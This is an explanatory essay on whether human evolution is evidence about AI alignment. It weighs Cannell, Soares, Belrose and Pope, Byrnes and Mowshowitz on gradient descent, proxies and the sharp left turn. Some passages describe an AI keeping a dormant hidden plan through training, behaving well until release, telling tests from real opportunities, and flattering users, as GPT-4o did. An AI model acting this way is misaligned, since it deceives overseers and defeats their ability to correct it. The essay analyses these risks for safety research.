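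Her broader criterion is easier to meet, so meeting it is less reassuring. Almost any capable agent has reason to keep existing, whatever else it wants, so humanity's success at surviving is little evidence of whether people kept the objective that shaped them. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would suggest that advanced systems will be good at surviving, which is less specific than what developers were hoping for.

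### TekhneMakre's two genes

In the comments on Cannell's essay, TekhneMakre objects to Cannell's measure itself, arguing that natural selection favours genes whose share of the population rises, not genes that increase the number of organisms or the total number of gene copies. TekhneMakre imagines two genes to show how much a gene's share can diverge from those totals. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but every copy of A makes every member, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse.

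Some illustrative numbers make the result clear. Suppose A gives its carriers a 5 percent advantage, and that when everyone has it, it cuts everyone's reproduction by 20 percent. Let p be the share of the population that carries it. Compared with the old level, reproduction is then

- non-carriers: 1 − 0.2p
- carriers: 1.05 × (1 − 0.2p)

The harm falls on both groups equally, so it cancels out of the competition between them. In each generation the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.05, however much damage the gene is doing. To go from 1 percent to 99 percent, that ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes

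ln(9,801) / ln(1.05) ≈ 188 generations

Average reproduction, (1 + 0.05p)(1 − 0.2p), keeps falling as A spreads. Once everyone carries A, it is 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times its original level. If the species had been just replacing itself, and nothing else changed, its population would now halve about every four generations.

Suppose gene B lowers its carriers' reproduction by 5 percent but would raise everyone's by 20 percent if the whole species had it. That species would reproduce at 1.14 times the old level. But B's share would shrink steadily, from 99 percent to 1 percent in about 179 generations.

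A real species might escape extinction, since a smaller population often leaves more food for each survivor. TekhneMakre also notes that the example assumes a species whose environment is already full. While a species is spreading into empty territory, selecting for a larger share is nearly the same as selecting for larger numbers.

Cannell answers that selection works on groups and species as well as on genes. If gene A drives its carriers to extinction, lineages that can suppress such genes will replace the carriers, and genomes contain defences against stretches of DNA that copy themselves in ways that harm the organism. TekhneMakre accepts that selection between species exists but thinks it contributed very little to the design of humans, compared with selection among genes within the population. Declaring an extreme result of the search to have been its goal all along would make misalignment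 impossible by definition.

The two-gene example seems to settle this point. Natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, which can make a species either more or less numerous. Human numbers therefore cannot show that the search got what it was selecting for. The example doesn't make humans a failure either, because the shares in any gene pool add up to 100 percent, so a whole species cannot score well or badly by this measure.

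TekhneMakre eventually gave up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, reasoning that evolution has no long-run preferences to be misaligned with. TekhneMakre kept a narrower claim, that humans are an example of "selection-misalignment". This term means inner misalignment in the broad sense, without implying that evolution wanted anything.

Another commenter on Cannell's essay made the related point that the history of life so far is consistent with two objectives, making copies of genes in DNA or making copies in any medium that does the same job as DNA. Past success therefore gives no basis for choosing between them. If people someday move their minds into computers and abandon biology, the outcome would score zero on the first objective and could score very high on the second.

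### Survivors and missing ruins

Cannell raises a difficulty with his own evidence, which is that only a species that survived its own intelligence can look back and ask how things went. If 90 percent of species that become intelligent stopped reproducing, members of the other 10 percent would all find that their species had survived, just as they would if the failure rate were 1 percent. Human survival is therefore not evidence for one rate over the other.

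The absence of ruins offers a way around this, because humans could have survived and still found the remains of a species that had not. But that absence is informative only if other species reached human-level technology. If ten earlier species had done so, each with a 90 percent chance of dying out, the chance that none died out would be one in ten billion. If no earlier species had, there would be no failures to find, whatever the failure rate. An earlier species that survived would also be hard to overlook, and there is no sign of one. The simplest reading is that human-level intelligence has been rare on Earth. That leaves a sample of one, and humans had to survive to be able to observe it.

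Survivorship explains why anyone exists to ask the question, but less obviously why there are eight billion people rather than a few hundred thousand. The size of the population may also partly reflect a selection effect, since an observer picked at random is more likely to belong to a numerous species. Cannell suggests in a footnote that selection effects could even favour his side. A civilisation that succeeded might run many simulations of its own history, so most observers in a history like ours would be inside such simulations. This argument relies on a guess about the future, a kind of evidence he repeatedly refuses to accept from his critics.

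### What people want, and how many children they have

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), published a year before Cannell's essay, Soares argues from people's preferences rather than the size of the population. He imagines someone offering to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that is better at identifying safe places to settle with plenty of food. The offer includes an adjustment to keep the person just as attractive to partners. In a harsher version, the person dies and their atoms become a machine that spreads their genes as effectively as those atoms can. A being that cared only about genetic fitness would gladly accept, but Soares expects most people to be appalled. He also asks whether parents whose children moved into silicon bodies, with no genomes, would feel that almost everything of value had been lost.

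Answers to strange hypotheticals are weak evidence about motives, for people as for language models. Someone who refused every offer of brain surgery from a stranger would probably leave more descendants than someone who accepted. But ordinary behaviour also suggests that people don't maximise fitness. TekhneMakre observes that few men are keen to donate sperm, though it would be an easy way to have more offspring, and that many couples who could raise children take care not to. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller commented on Soares's essay that his field stopped describing animals as fitness maximisers in the late 1980s, and now describes them as carrying out particular adaptations, which track things such as food, mates and kin that used to go along with fitness. *Some humans are fitness maximizers* offered a rebuttal, but its author later marked it as deprecated and withdrew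 the claim.

Cannell disputes some of this. He says that people do want reproductive success, to varying degrees, and that some pursue it hard. But he judges success by the species as a whole and expects many of its members to fall short. The deeper disagreement is over what people's actual aims imply. Anyone who wanted children has so far had to copy DNA to get them, so wanting children and wanting copies of one's genes have had much the same results. TekhneMakre adds that people develop technology for many reasons, technology brings power, and a powerful species tends to become numerous for a while. Because a wide range of goals would produce that growth, it reveals people's goals only once they are powerful enough to stop doing what was only a means to those goals.

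Cannell replies that calling the growth temporary assumes the conclusion, and that a prediction of failure is not evidence of failure. He is right that nobody has yet observed the failure. But as TekhneMakre points out, we can observe people's present motives when they say they hope to leave biology behind, and motives are a reasonable basis for a forecast.

Birth rates are the closest thing to a current test. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The rate is below 2.1, the usual figure for a stable population, in more than half of all countries and areas, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* (2024). IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports on an August 2026 paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who put the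 worldwide replacement rate nearer 2.20, because more children die young in poor countries, and conclude that humanity is probably already below it. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN's central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Population size is a poor guide to how well human drives are working now. A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because so many of its members are still of childbearing age. PRB, a population research organisation, calls this momentum. Today's population therefore partly reflects how many children people wanted a generation or two ago.

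Some of Cannell's defenders answer that natural selection will correct the decline, because groups that have more children will replace those that have fewer. The regional figures give this limited support. According to Our World in Data (2024), Africa has almost 4 births per woman, while Europe, the Americas and Asia are close to 2 or below it. But Africa's rate was almost 7 in the 1970s, and the UN expects it to approach 2 by the end of the century. An inherited wish for more children could still spread, but slowly. Even if carriers of some variant had three children for every two that other people had, an enormous advantage, the variant would need about 23 generations to spread from 1 to 99 percent of the population. At 25 years per generation, that is nearly six centuries.

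Fertility slightly below replacement does not amount to extinction, and a species of eight billion has a lot of time for things to change. But it shows that the same drives that produced rapid growth in one set of conditions can produce decline in another within a couple of generations.

### Avoiding failure or coming near the maximum

Cannell and his critics agree more than it appears, because part of their dispute is about what counts as success. One commenter guessed that a future in which people successfully aligned AI with their own wishes would achieve about 1 percent of what natural selection could have got from beings who really cared about copying their genes, and called that a failure of evolution. Cannell was willing to call an outcome like that a success, by which he meant only that the score does not collapse to around zero. He argued that the richest people are considered successful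 at getting rich even though they have about $100 billion and perhaps $100 trillion is attainable.

Humans already look bad by the more demanding standard. As Grace describes it, the usual accusation is that in a time this rich, people would have families of fifty children if they cared about spreading their genes. The rate of 2.25 births per woman is less than 5 percent of that.

It is fair to use Cannell's low bar against the claim that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, because that claim also concerns a score of zero. The result is harder to apply to human welfare. Copies of genes add up, so a tenth as many copies is a tenth of the score, but it isn't clear that welfare works this way. One commenter noted that, by total body mass, cattle are the only mammals more successful than humans, because people breed them for food. If an AI kept large numbers of people for its own purposes, humanity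 would avoid a score of zero on Cannell's measure, but few people would call that outcome a success.

The human score has stayed above zero because people keep copying their genes, partly because they want children and partly because a human body cannot exist without genes. An AI that could maintain its own machines would have no comparable dependence on people. Soares makes the stronger claim that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good, because powerful optimisation tends to exaggerate any mismatch. This is more open to argument than his claim about human motives, as he acknowledges. But Cannell's historical evidence doesn't count against this stronger claim, since the evidence comes from a period when people could not do without their genes.

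### Whether selection tends to make decent minds

The case from character does not depend on these numbers. In a common form described by Soares, it says that an AI will have limited computing power, as a human brain does, and will live among others who treat it according to whether they can understand and trust it. Similar pressures, on this view, made people fair, honest and cooperative. If they did the same for AI, it would matter less that the system had unusual tastes in other respects. Soares calls this wishful thinking about where human niceness came from, but leaves his argument for another time.

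One objection is that the inference is circular. People judge human values by those same values, which natural selection did much to shape. If evolution had produced intelligent creatures who thought it right to abandon the weak, they would presumably also conclude that evolution produces decent minds. Intelligent creatures can be expected to approve of their own values whichever values a search produces, so their approval provides very little evidence about the search.

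The charge does not defeat the whole argument. People condemn much human behaviour, so their standard does not simply copy how they act. Some of the relevant facts can also be established without a moral standard. People often keep agreements with strangers, and they often help people they are not related to. One can ask what produced this behaviour without first deciding that it is good.

A less circular test is how humans treat creatures with different interests and much less power, since people would be in the same position relative to a far more capable AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with gorillas, whose survival now depends entirely on humans. They also note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. Some people work hard to protect gorillas, but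 for gorillas the results of human evolution have been mixed at best.

Boudry and Friederich also address where cooperation comes from. They hold that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism evolves only under particular conditions. One is kinship. According to a rule worked out by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so a sacrifice that costs the helper one offspring pays, in genetic terms, if it gives a sibling more than two. The other condition is reciprocity. In a simple version, helping someone pays when wb > c, where b is now the value of the help that comes back and w is the chance of meeting again. If the help returned is worth three times what it costs to give, the parties need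 a better than one-in-three chance of another meeting.

Selection alone guarantees neither condition. A system that shares no genes with people has r = 0, and one that gains nothing from their help has b close to zero. Boudry and Friederich report that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects this of systems much more capable than people, and predicts that natural selection among such systems would make them selfish. Cannell's account of empathy also relies on special conditions, since he traces it to the genes that people shared with their family and tribe. He hopes engineers can study the mechanisms behind empathy and reproduce them, but it would then come from deliberate design rather than from the search alone.

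Human kindness extends beyond what selection favours under these formulas. People send money to strangers they will never meet and nurse injured animals that cannot repay them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the search produced what it selected for. If a drive that evolved to help relatives and partners now reaches far beyond them, then, like the taste for sugar, it is a proxy that no longer tracks reproductive success. Human kindness may therefore be a case of the inner misalignment that Cannell regards as insignificant. If so, it shows that a misaligned drive can turn out well by human standards, but not that such drives usually do.

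Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks's prediction because they think AI development has so far resembled domestication more than life in the wild. Humans decide which systems to copy, change or discard, so selection produces the traits humans choose. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people prevented aggressive animals from breeding, and some fighting breeds are vicious because people bred them to be. The two philosophers stress that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, and a military that bred AI systems for lethality would get lethal ones. Boudry and Friederich would expect the selfishness Hendrycks fears if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete without supervision.

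On this account, decency depends on what the selectors reward and how well they can see what they are selecting. For most of history, breeders chose plants and animals by their visible traits and knew nothing about their genes. This usually worked, but sometimes a dormant gene became active again and made a food crop poisonous, as happened with some varieties of potato.

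## The case that gradient descent gives more control than evolution had

Someone training a neural network can calculate which way to change every parameter to improve the scored behaviour, whereas a breeder can choose only among the plants that happen to grow. Belrose and Pope think this difference makes evolution a poor guide to AI. In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their main claims at length.

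### The control that Belrose and Pope have in mind

Belrose had already set out the argument in September 2023, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research. Her main comparison is with bringing up children. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Brain scanners show only coarse traces of its activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the neurons. Parents therefore have to influence children from outside, by example, reward and punishment, and children sometimes rebel and do the opposite. Even so, most people absorb the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. Belrose takes this as a sign that better tools could achieve a great deal.

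Developers of neural networks have those tools. They can read and change every parameter, and they choose everything the model sees. They can also reset the model after each experiment and run it again, so it never adapts to being studied. Most importantly, they have backpropagation, which finds the slope of the loss for every parameter in one pass. It works backwards through the network from the output, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer.

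Belrose also argues from the innate reward system found in almost every animal with a brain. This system adjusts neurons directly, which she calls a crude form of white-box control. In people it reliably produces empathy for friends, parental feeling and a desire for revenge, using signals simple enough for the genome to encode. She infers that similarly simple rewards could align an AI of human ability, and notes that developers already use learned reward functions far too complex to fit in a genome. She expects such an AI to end up with "the obvious values", meaning those that a psychologist watching it in training would say it had.

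Byrnes thinks this account gives parents credit that belongs to evolution. He considers it almost as odd to say that adults shape children into kind people as to say that adults give them four-chambered hearts. He guesses that the innate drives behind compassion would take a few hundred lines of pseudocode to write down, but nobody knows what those lines are. Training on human ratings approximates the preferences of adults rather than these drives, and the two differ as an adult's sense of humour differs from the brain mechanism that makes a baby laugh. Byrnes allows that a reward function might capture adult preferences well. But then the human case shows only that some simple reward system can produce decent people, and developers are using a different one.

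### One slope, two ways of finding it

Belrose and Pope's strongest point is about the search process, and a short derivation shows how much of it holds. Natural selection has no access to gradients, but a large enough population still follows one.

Let θ be a list of n numbers describing the average member of a population. Each member differs from the average by a small random mutation σε, where the n entries of ε are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the mutations. Members reproduce in proportion to their fitness, F. If offspring copy their parents, the population's average then shifts by

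Δθ = σ E[F(θ + σε) ε] / E[F(θ + σε)]

When σ is small, F(θ + σε) is close to F(θ) + σ ε·∇F(θ). The first term contributes nothing to the numerator, because mutations in opposite directions cancel. The second leaves σ∇F(θ), so

Δθ ≈ σ² ∇F(θ) / F(θ) = σ² ∇log F(θ)

On average, the population moves up the slope of log fitness. If fitness is F = e^(−L), where L is the loss, the average shift is −σ²∇L, which is the gradient descent update with learning rate σ².

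In the toy model with loss (θ − 3)², a gradient step from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 goes to 0.6. An unlimited population starting from the same point, with normally distributed mutations and σ² = 0.1, moves its average to 0.5. When the learning rate and σ² are both 0.01, the two methods reach 0.06 and about 0.0588, so they agree more closely as the mutations get smaller.

Real populations are limited, however, and this is where gradient descent pulls ahead. Each mutant changes all n parameters at once and returns a single score, which gives almost no information about which change deserves the credit. An estimate of the slope from N mutants has a relative error of about

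√(n / N)

For a model with a billion parameters, a billion trials give an estimate of the slope with an error as large as the slope itself. Cutting the error to 1 percent would take ten trillion trials. A backward pass computes the slope directly and takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once. The formula understates the error for evolution, because it assumes that the searcher subtracts the unmutated model's score from each result. A natural population makes no such correction and also drifts at random.

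Gradient descent is noisy too, since each step uses only a small batch of data, but it does not have to guess the effect of each parameter. Evolutionary search can also work on large models, and researchers have used it to fine-tune language models. A poor estimate of the slope can still lead to progress if most of its errors lie in directions that hardly affect the score.

Reinforcement learning keeps only part of the advantage, because the reward is only a number. If a long task ends in a single score, that score covers thousands of decisions, and white-box access to the model does not reveal which of them were good.

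### Whether the shared slope means anything

Pope had earlier criticised Yudkowsky in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. In a comment on it, a reader paraphrased Yudkowsky's view as being that evolution is the primary example of using gradient descent to align a system, and that evolution failed to make people pursue genetic fitness. The derivation shows how someone could mean the reader's wording almost literally.

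Pope rejects the inference from evolution to machine learning altogether. In his comments on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares's response to the essay, he compares it to reasoning from dairy products to cheesy humour. He argues that both processes are called "optimisation" but that their results have different causes. If humans diverged from genetic fitness because of features peculiar to evolution, that divergence is no reason to expect the same from AI. He develops the case in a separate essay on evolution.

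The derivation cannot settle this dispute. It assumes small mutations and a fixed measure of fitness, whereas real fitness depends on what other organisms are doing. It also assumes that both searches adjust the same numbers to improve the same score, but evolution selects genes for leaving descendants, while training adjusts weights to predict text. So the shared slope does not show that training will repeat what happened to humans. But it does count against the claim that evolution produced proxies because it did not compute slopes, since even a population large enough to follow its slope perfectly would be following only the slope of reproductive success.

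Gradient descent's extra precision can make a model's final values more predictable without correcting them, as a small example shows. Suppose a model gives weight a to whether an answer helps the user and weight b to whether it looks helpful, and the two always coincide in training. Let the loss be (a + b − 1)². Its slopes for a and b are identical, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If the model starts at a = 0 and b = 0.4, it ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, which still gives more weight to looking helpful. An evolving population would also bring the sum close to 1, but random mutation would make the difference wander.

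Gradient descent is therefore more predictable, and a developer who knew the starting values could forecast the result. But following the exact slope does not favour real help over the appearance of help. To favour real help, the developer has to add examples where the two differ and score them correctly. Belrose and Pope are right that developers can do this, since they choose the data, but developers first have to know which distinction the data is missing.

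Yudkowsky has pointed to another difference between the searches, the information bottleneck of the genome. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most 2 bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. That is roughly one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Natural selection therefore couldn't set a person's synapses one by one, only the rules by which a brain grows and learns, whereas gradient descent changes a network's weights directly.

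The genome's limited capacity can support either side of the argument. Without that bottleneck, developers can put far more detail about what they want into a model than selection could put into a newborn. But a bottleneck also favours compact, general solutions, while a network with billions of weights can fit its training examples with many separate habits that may not produce consistent behaviour in other situations. The extra capacity improves a model's values only if the data and rewards contain the detail that developers want.

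### Whether training would remove a hidden plan

The essay's boldest claim is that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick", as Belrose puts it in her September version. She argues that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost surely make this less likely, because gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and murder plots do not improve human feedback. The joint essay, in the passage that Byrnes quotes, gives a slightly different reason, which is that training can dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and rebuild it into circuits that directly improve performance.

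The chain rule makes it possible to check this. Let a now stand for the activity of some circuit when the model processes a training example, and let w be one of the weights that produce it. If w affects the output only through this circuit, then

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) × (∂a/∂w)

The first factor measures how the loss responds to the circuit's activity, and the second measures how that activity responds to the weight w. Belrose is right that the calculation covers everything in the network, but the product is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose the circuit switches on only when the input contains proof that nobody can shut the model down, and no training example comes close to containing such proof. Then a small change in w doesn't affect the circuit's activity, so the second factor is zero on every example and gradient descent leaves w unchanged. The weights that pass the circuit's output onward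 get no gradient either, because that output is zero. If a circuit is active but has no effect on the model's answers, the first factor is zero, and gradient descent again leaves w unchanged.

Other parts of training can still wear the circuit away. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes a fraction 10⁻⁵ of a weight, then after 100,000 steps

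(1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

so 37 percent of it remains. If the signal passes through two such weights in a row, its strength falls to about 14 percent. After a million steps, almost nothing would be left of either weight. So there is a real pressure against unused machinery, as Belrose says, but its strength depends on a setting and on the length of training, and a shorter run could end with the circuit still working.

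A plan against people would draw on the model's knowledge of people, computers and language, which it uses constantly for ordinary work. The plan would therefore share weights with that work, and training keeps changing those weights for unrelated reasons. This might break the plan early, or it might maintain the parts the plan needs. One commenter on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* agrees with the optimists here, arguing that evolution removes useless junk slowly, while gradient descent puts everything to use so readily that networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The commenter does not think this makes alignment trivial.

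Forgetting happens to weights that the new training examples use. A completely dormant circuit survives gradient descent more easily than an unused gene survives evolution. Mutations damage unused genes as well as useful ones, and the genes decay when selection no longer removes the damaged copies, as some vision genes have in cave fish. Gradient descent causes no similar damage unless developers add it.

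A plan that isn't dormant may still survive training if it helps the model score well. *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, from the blog Cold Takes, discusses models that "play the training game", meaning they behave in whatever way earns the most reward. Suppose a model has a goal its developers would not approve of, and predicts that good answers now will lead to its release later. The plan then contributes to the good answers, so training may strengthen the circuits behind it. Belrose's remark that murder plots don't improve human feedback applies to the murder itself, but not to the part of the plan that involves behaving well until then.

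Her appeal to simplicity is a better reply. A model whose only goal is to give good answers can reach them without first reasoning from a secret goal, and gradient descent might find that simpler approach first. Cold Takes is sceptical, because expecting a powerful model not to play the training game means claiming that gradient descent is consistently suboptimal in a particular, known way. Researchers would need to predict such failures correctly many times before the claim became convincing. That demand is fair wherever playing the game earns a higher score, for instance by exploiting human raters' mistakes. It has less force when an honest model would score equally well, since gradient descent could then produce the honest model without being suboptimal.

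Byrnes offers people as a counterexample. A person can keep a secret desire through years and millions of thoughts. He suspects that the brain edits its desires with a much cruder learning rule than gradient descent. Belrose answered that she saw no reason to expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire. Both remarks weaken the human example as evidence about AI. If the brain's learning rule is cruder, or never acted against the desire, we can infer little from its survival about what gradient descent would do to a desire that lowered an AI's score.

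### Having the weights and understanding them

Byrnes tried to settle the dispute over the phrase "white box" with two facts he hoped everyone could accept. First, if a language model reliably answers "apple" after some prompt, explaining why it did not answer "banana" might take decades. Engineers could usually explain an aeroplane's tendency to pitch left, or an odd behaviour in Linux, far sooner. Second, anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and internal activity and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do to a mouse, let alone a person.

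Soares writes that having the weights is a reason for hope, but that research into what they do has been slow. He expects this research to expose inefficiencies in how models work before anyone learns from it how to align AI, and he expects companies to use those findings to build more capable models. The success of crude methods so far doesn't reassure him either. He compares it to the fact that squirrels haven't invented birth control, which is no evidence about what they would do if they were smarter.

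Pope replied that the essay's case rests on the method of optimisation and not on understanding, but did not address these points about research. Belrose made the same argument when a reader complained that the term "white box" was confusing. She thinks the term is justified because running a gradient-based optimiser on a neural network costs essentially nothing. She added that she was deliberately trying to replace the usual description of neural networks as black boxes, which she considers a bad framing.

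Pope is right about what the essay claims. Anyone can fit a curve without being able to explain its coefficients, and gradient descent often produces the behaviour it is scored on. But gradient descent cannot supply the score. Belrose's own account of alignment in *AI pause will likely backfire* describes a loop in which developers evaluate a system's behaviour, choose a correction and carry it out. Once somebody has noticed what is wrong, gradient descent is extremely good at working out and applying the correction.

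OpenAI had full access to the weights of its GPT-4o update, but it still released a model that flattered users because it had no test for flattery. In 2023, Belrose had found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, setting aside users' deliberate attempts to manipulate it. Two years later, the same kind of training produced its flattering successor.

A more capable system would make the first step of the loop harder. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement in which OpenAI acknowledges that its methods depend on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Belrose and Pope think each generation of controllable AI can help control the next.

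Soares and Pope also disagree about what it means for values to be easy to learn. Soares read the essay as confusing an AI's ability to work out what people want, which he never doubted, with its caring about what they want. He imagines training an AI on a record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it reasons just as he did. Because its motives would differ from von Neumann's, the same style of reasoning might lead the AI to conclude that it is obviously not human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that before helping them it should find out what it really wants.

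Pope answered that the essay was about caring as well. The essay's claim is that human values are easy for a network to learn and connect to its decisions, and easier than other features it might use. An AI whose abilities grew along any natural path would then become aligned before it could destroy civilisation. If true, this directly answers Soares's worry about motives. But the precision of gradient descent does not establish which solutions training reaches first, because a search that follows the slope exactly would reach bad values just as efficiently if they were easier to learn.

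### Systems that keep learning

Byrnes mainly objects that the essay assumes the most powerful future AI will learn much as today's language models do. He expects a system more like a brain, in which one part chooses actions, another estimates how well things will turn out, and both rely on an internal model of the world. Such a system would keep adjusting its weights as it worked.

Several of the essay's arguments would then no longer be well supported. Developers could not rely on earlier experiments, because even reading a newspaper would change the system they had tested. Controlling everything the system sees would also matter less, because it might change a great deal just by thinking, as a person can have an important idea about string theory while lying in bed. Byrnes argues only that the essay gives no reason to think such an AI would be easy to control, not that it would be harder.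 He is concerned because some of the people building other kinds of AI read the essay as confirmation that their work is safe. If future AI does resemble language models, he finds many of both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments plausible.

Belrose said the arguments hold for almost any system that developers align by white-box optimisation, not just language models. She said developers can include continual learning in their experiments by letting the system learn for a while in various environments and observing the results. She conceded that such learning is less stable, but argued that instability damages abilities as well as alignment. Critics would need a specific reason to think it damages alignment more, and in ways that nobody would notice.

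Her reply shows that part of the argument about experiments still holds. Developers could save a copy of a system that keeps learning, restore it after each trial and compare what it becomes under different conditions. But they would still be testing possible futures of the system, not the one its users will give it. Resetting the copy also erases only its memory of previous tests, and Soares's reply suggests that the model could still recognise the present one. He expects a capable AI to find many ways of telling a simulated opportunity from a real one.

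Byrnes would not lower his estimate to 1 percent even if the technical problem were completely solved, because people might not use the solution. Someone who badly wants to win a war or invent a better solar cell may decide to build an AI that wants it just as badly. Others may think it wrong to make AI systems without aspirations of their own, or may be curious about what would happen. Belrose replied that the 1 percent figure leaves out misuse, and that well-behaved AI systems should be able to contain rogue ones, much as decent people have more or less contained dangerous ones for millennia. Pope gives a similar figure in *The conscience of AI*, an undated Oregon State University profile, putting the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1 percent and pointing out that experience has not borne out the worst predictions.

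These estimates also depend on the pace of progress. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in ability, which would leave developers little time to notice and correct faults. She expects that, by default, each new system will be only modestly more powerful than the last.

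## Which biological process AI training resembles

Gradient descent has no exact counterpart in nature, so any forecast of a model's values based on biology depends on which process one compares it with. Natural selection is the usual choice, but some writers prefer the learning that a brain does within one lifetime, and others the selective breeding of animals.

| Process | What changes | What counts as success | Who sets the standard | Values to expect |
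|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | The model's weights | Low loss or high reward | The developers | In dispute |
| Natural selection | Genes | Leaving descendants | Nobody | Proxies that separate from reproduction in new conditions |
| Learning in one lifetime | Connections between neurons | Innate reward and accurate prediction | The genome, while parents and culture supply much of the experience | Roughly those of the surrounding culture, within limits set by innate drives |
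| Selective breeding | Genes | The breeder's approval | The breeder | The traits the breeder checked, plus others that came along with them |

A model's weights are like genes because developers copy them from one instance to the next. They are also like the connections in a brain because they determine how the model processes information.

### Learning that died with the animal

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that natural selection is the wrong comparison for AI training. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry on, and selection among genes makes one small change per generation. Evolution was therefore an outer search over learning processes, each of which started from nothing. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour, and these changes accumulate until training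 ends.

The essay's main target is Soares's "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities outrun its good behaviour. People who expect one often cite human history, in which technology took off while brains hardly changed. Pope explains the takeoff with some arithmetic. If a brain makes two updates a second, then over a 20-year generation it makes

2 × 31.5 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

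which he gives as about 1.2 billion. Evolution takes one step in the same time. Once humans had culture, they could pass some of their learning on to their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

This comparison is rough because an update is not a fixed amount of knowledge, but the conclusion would hold even with large errors. If culture kept only one part in ten million, it would still be more than 100 times faster.

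On this account, human abilities grew rapidly because culture let people keep more of what brains learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development, where companies put most of their computing power into one large training run. Researchers have tried nested methods, with one learning process inside another. One such method used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process than on the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation. Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI systems start doing AI research or gathering their own training data. He expects this jump to be smaller than the human one, and thinks developers could study it in advance on existing systems.

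Pope's separate argument about values is that a modern brain learns in the modern world from birth. He sees ancient and modern people as different "training runs" on different data, so it is no surprise that they behave differently. The contraception example instead treats people as if their ancestors' environment had trained them and the modern world were their first test. On Pope's view, the AI equivalent would be two models with different training data, rather than one model that behaved well until its release.

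Pope's argument works better for what people learn than for what they are born with. Babies like sweet things before they know anything about food. Natural selection produced that taste in one environment, and the taste now operates in another, which is the pattern Pope says human history does not show. Contraception is a mixed case, because many people who grew up before the pill started using it as adults. Pope can answer that their brains were still learning, but then an AI that kept learning after release could change in the same way.

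### Whether an explained event is still evidence

Pope concludes that people should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI once they understand why human capabilities grew so quickly and see that the cause is absent from AI development. He imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because the "insane space clowns" who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn nothing from this about designing a fuel tank.

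Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that if a company like that had dominated the car market, people would have learned something about whether to trust companies to notice obvious dangers. He also imagines a different history, in which civilisation took millions of years of slow, steady progress and people consciously tried to spread their genes. It would be strange if that history made nobody less worried about AI, and if it would have been reassuring, the actual history must be at least slightly worrying.

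How worrying depends on a ratio. Let G be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend toward sudden jumps, and let J be the human jump. Seeing J multiplies the odds of G by

P(J | G) / P(J | not G)

Suppose G would have made the human jump certain. If Pope's explanation is right, the jump would have happened whether or not G is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the jump is not evidence about G. If someone gives Pope's explanation a 50 percent chance, and thinks the jump had a 10 percent chance if both it and G were false, the ratio is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. With 90 percent confidence in Pope's explanation, the ratio falls to 1.1. Mowshowitz is right that human history is evidence, but it is weak evidence for anyone who finds Pope's explanation fairly plausible.

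Mowshowitz also objects to Pope's conditions for repeating the human case. Pope says that a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own objective does not refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz asks why it must be billions, when an inner learner that is merely better at the things that matter could escape correction. He adds that natural selection did supervise human culture to some extent, since religious orders that forbade children stayed small. This supervision worked better when culture changed slowly. Mowshowitz's point does not refute Pope's list, which describes what it would take to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, but it does show that an AI could go wrong without meeting those conditions.

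Mowshowitz accepts the idea of separate training runs for the sake of argument, but it does not reassure him about values. It implies that a system's values depend heavily on the details of its training data and conditions. Developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new techniques, so each system's values could turn out differently.

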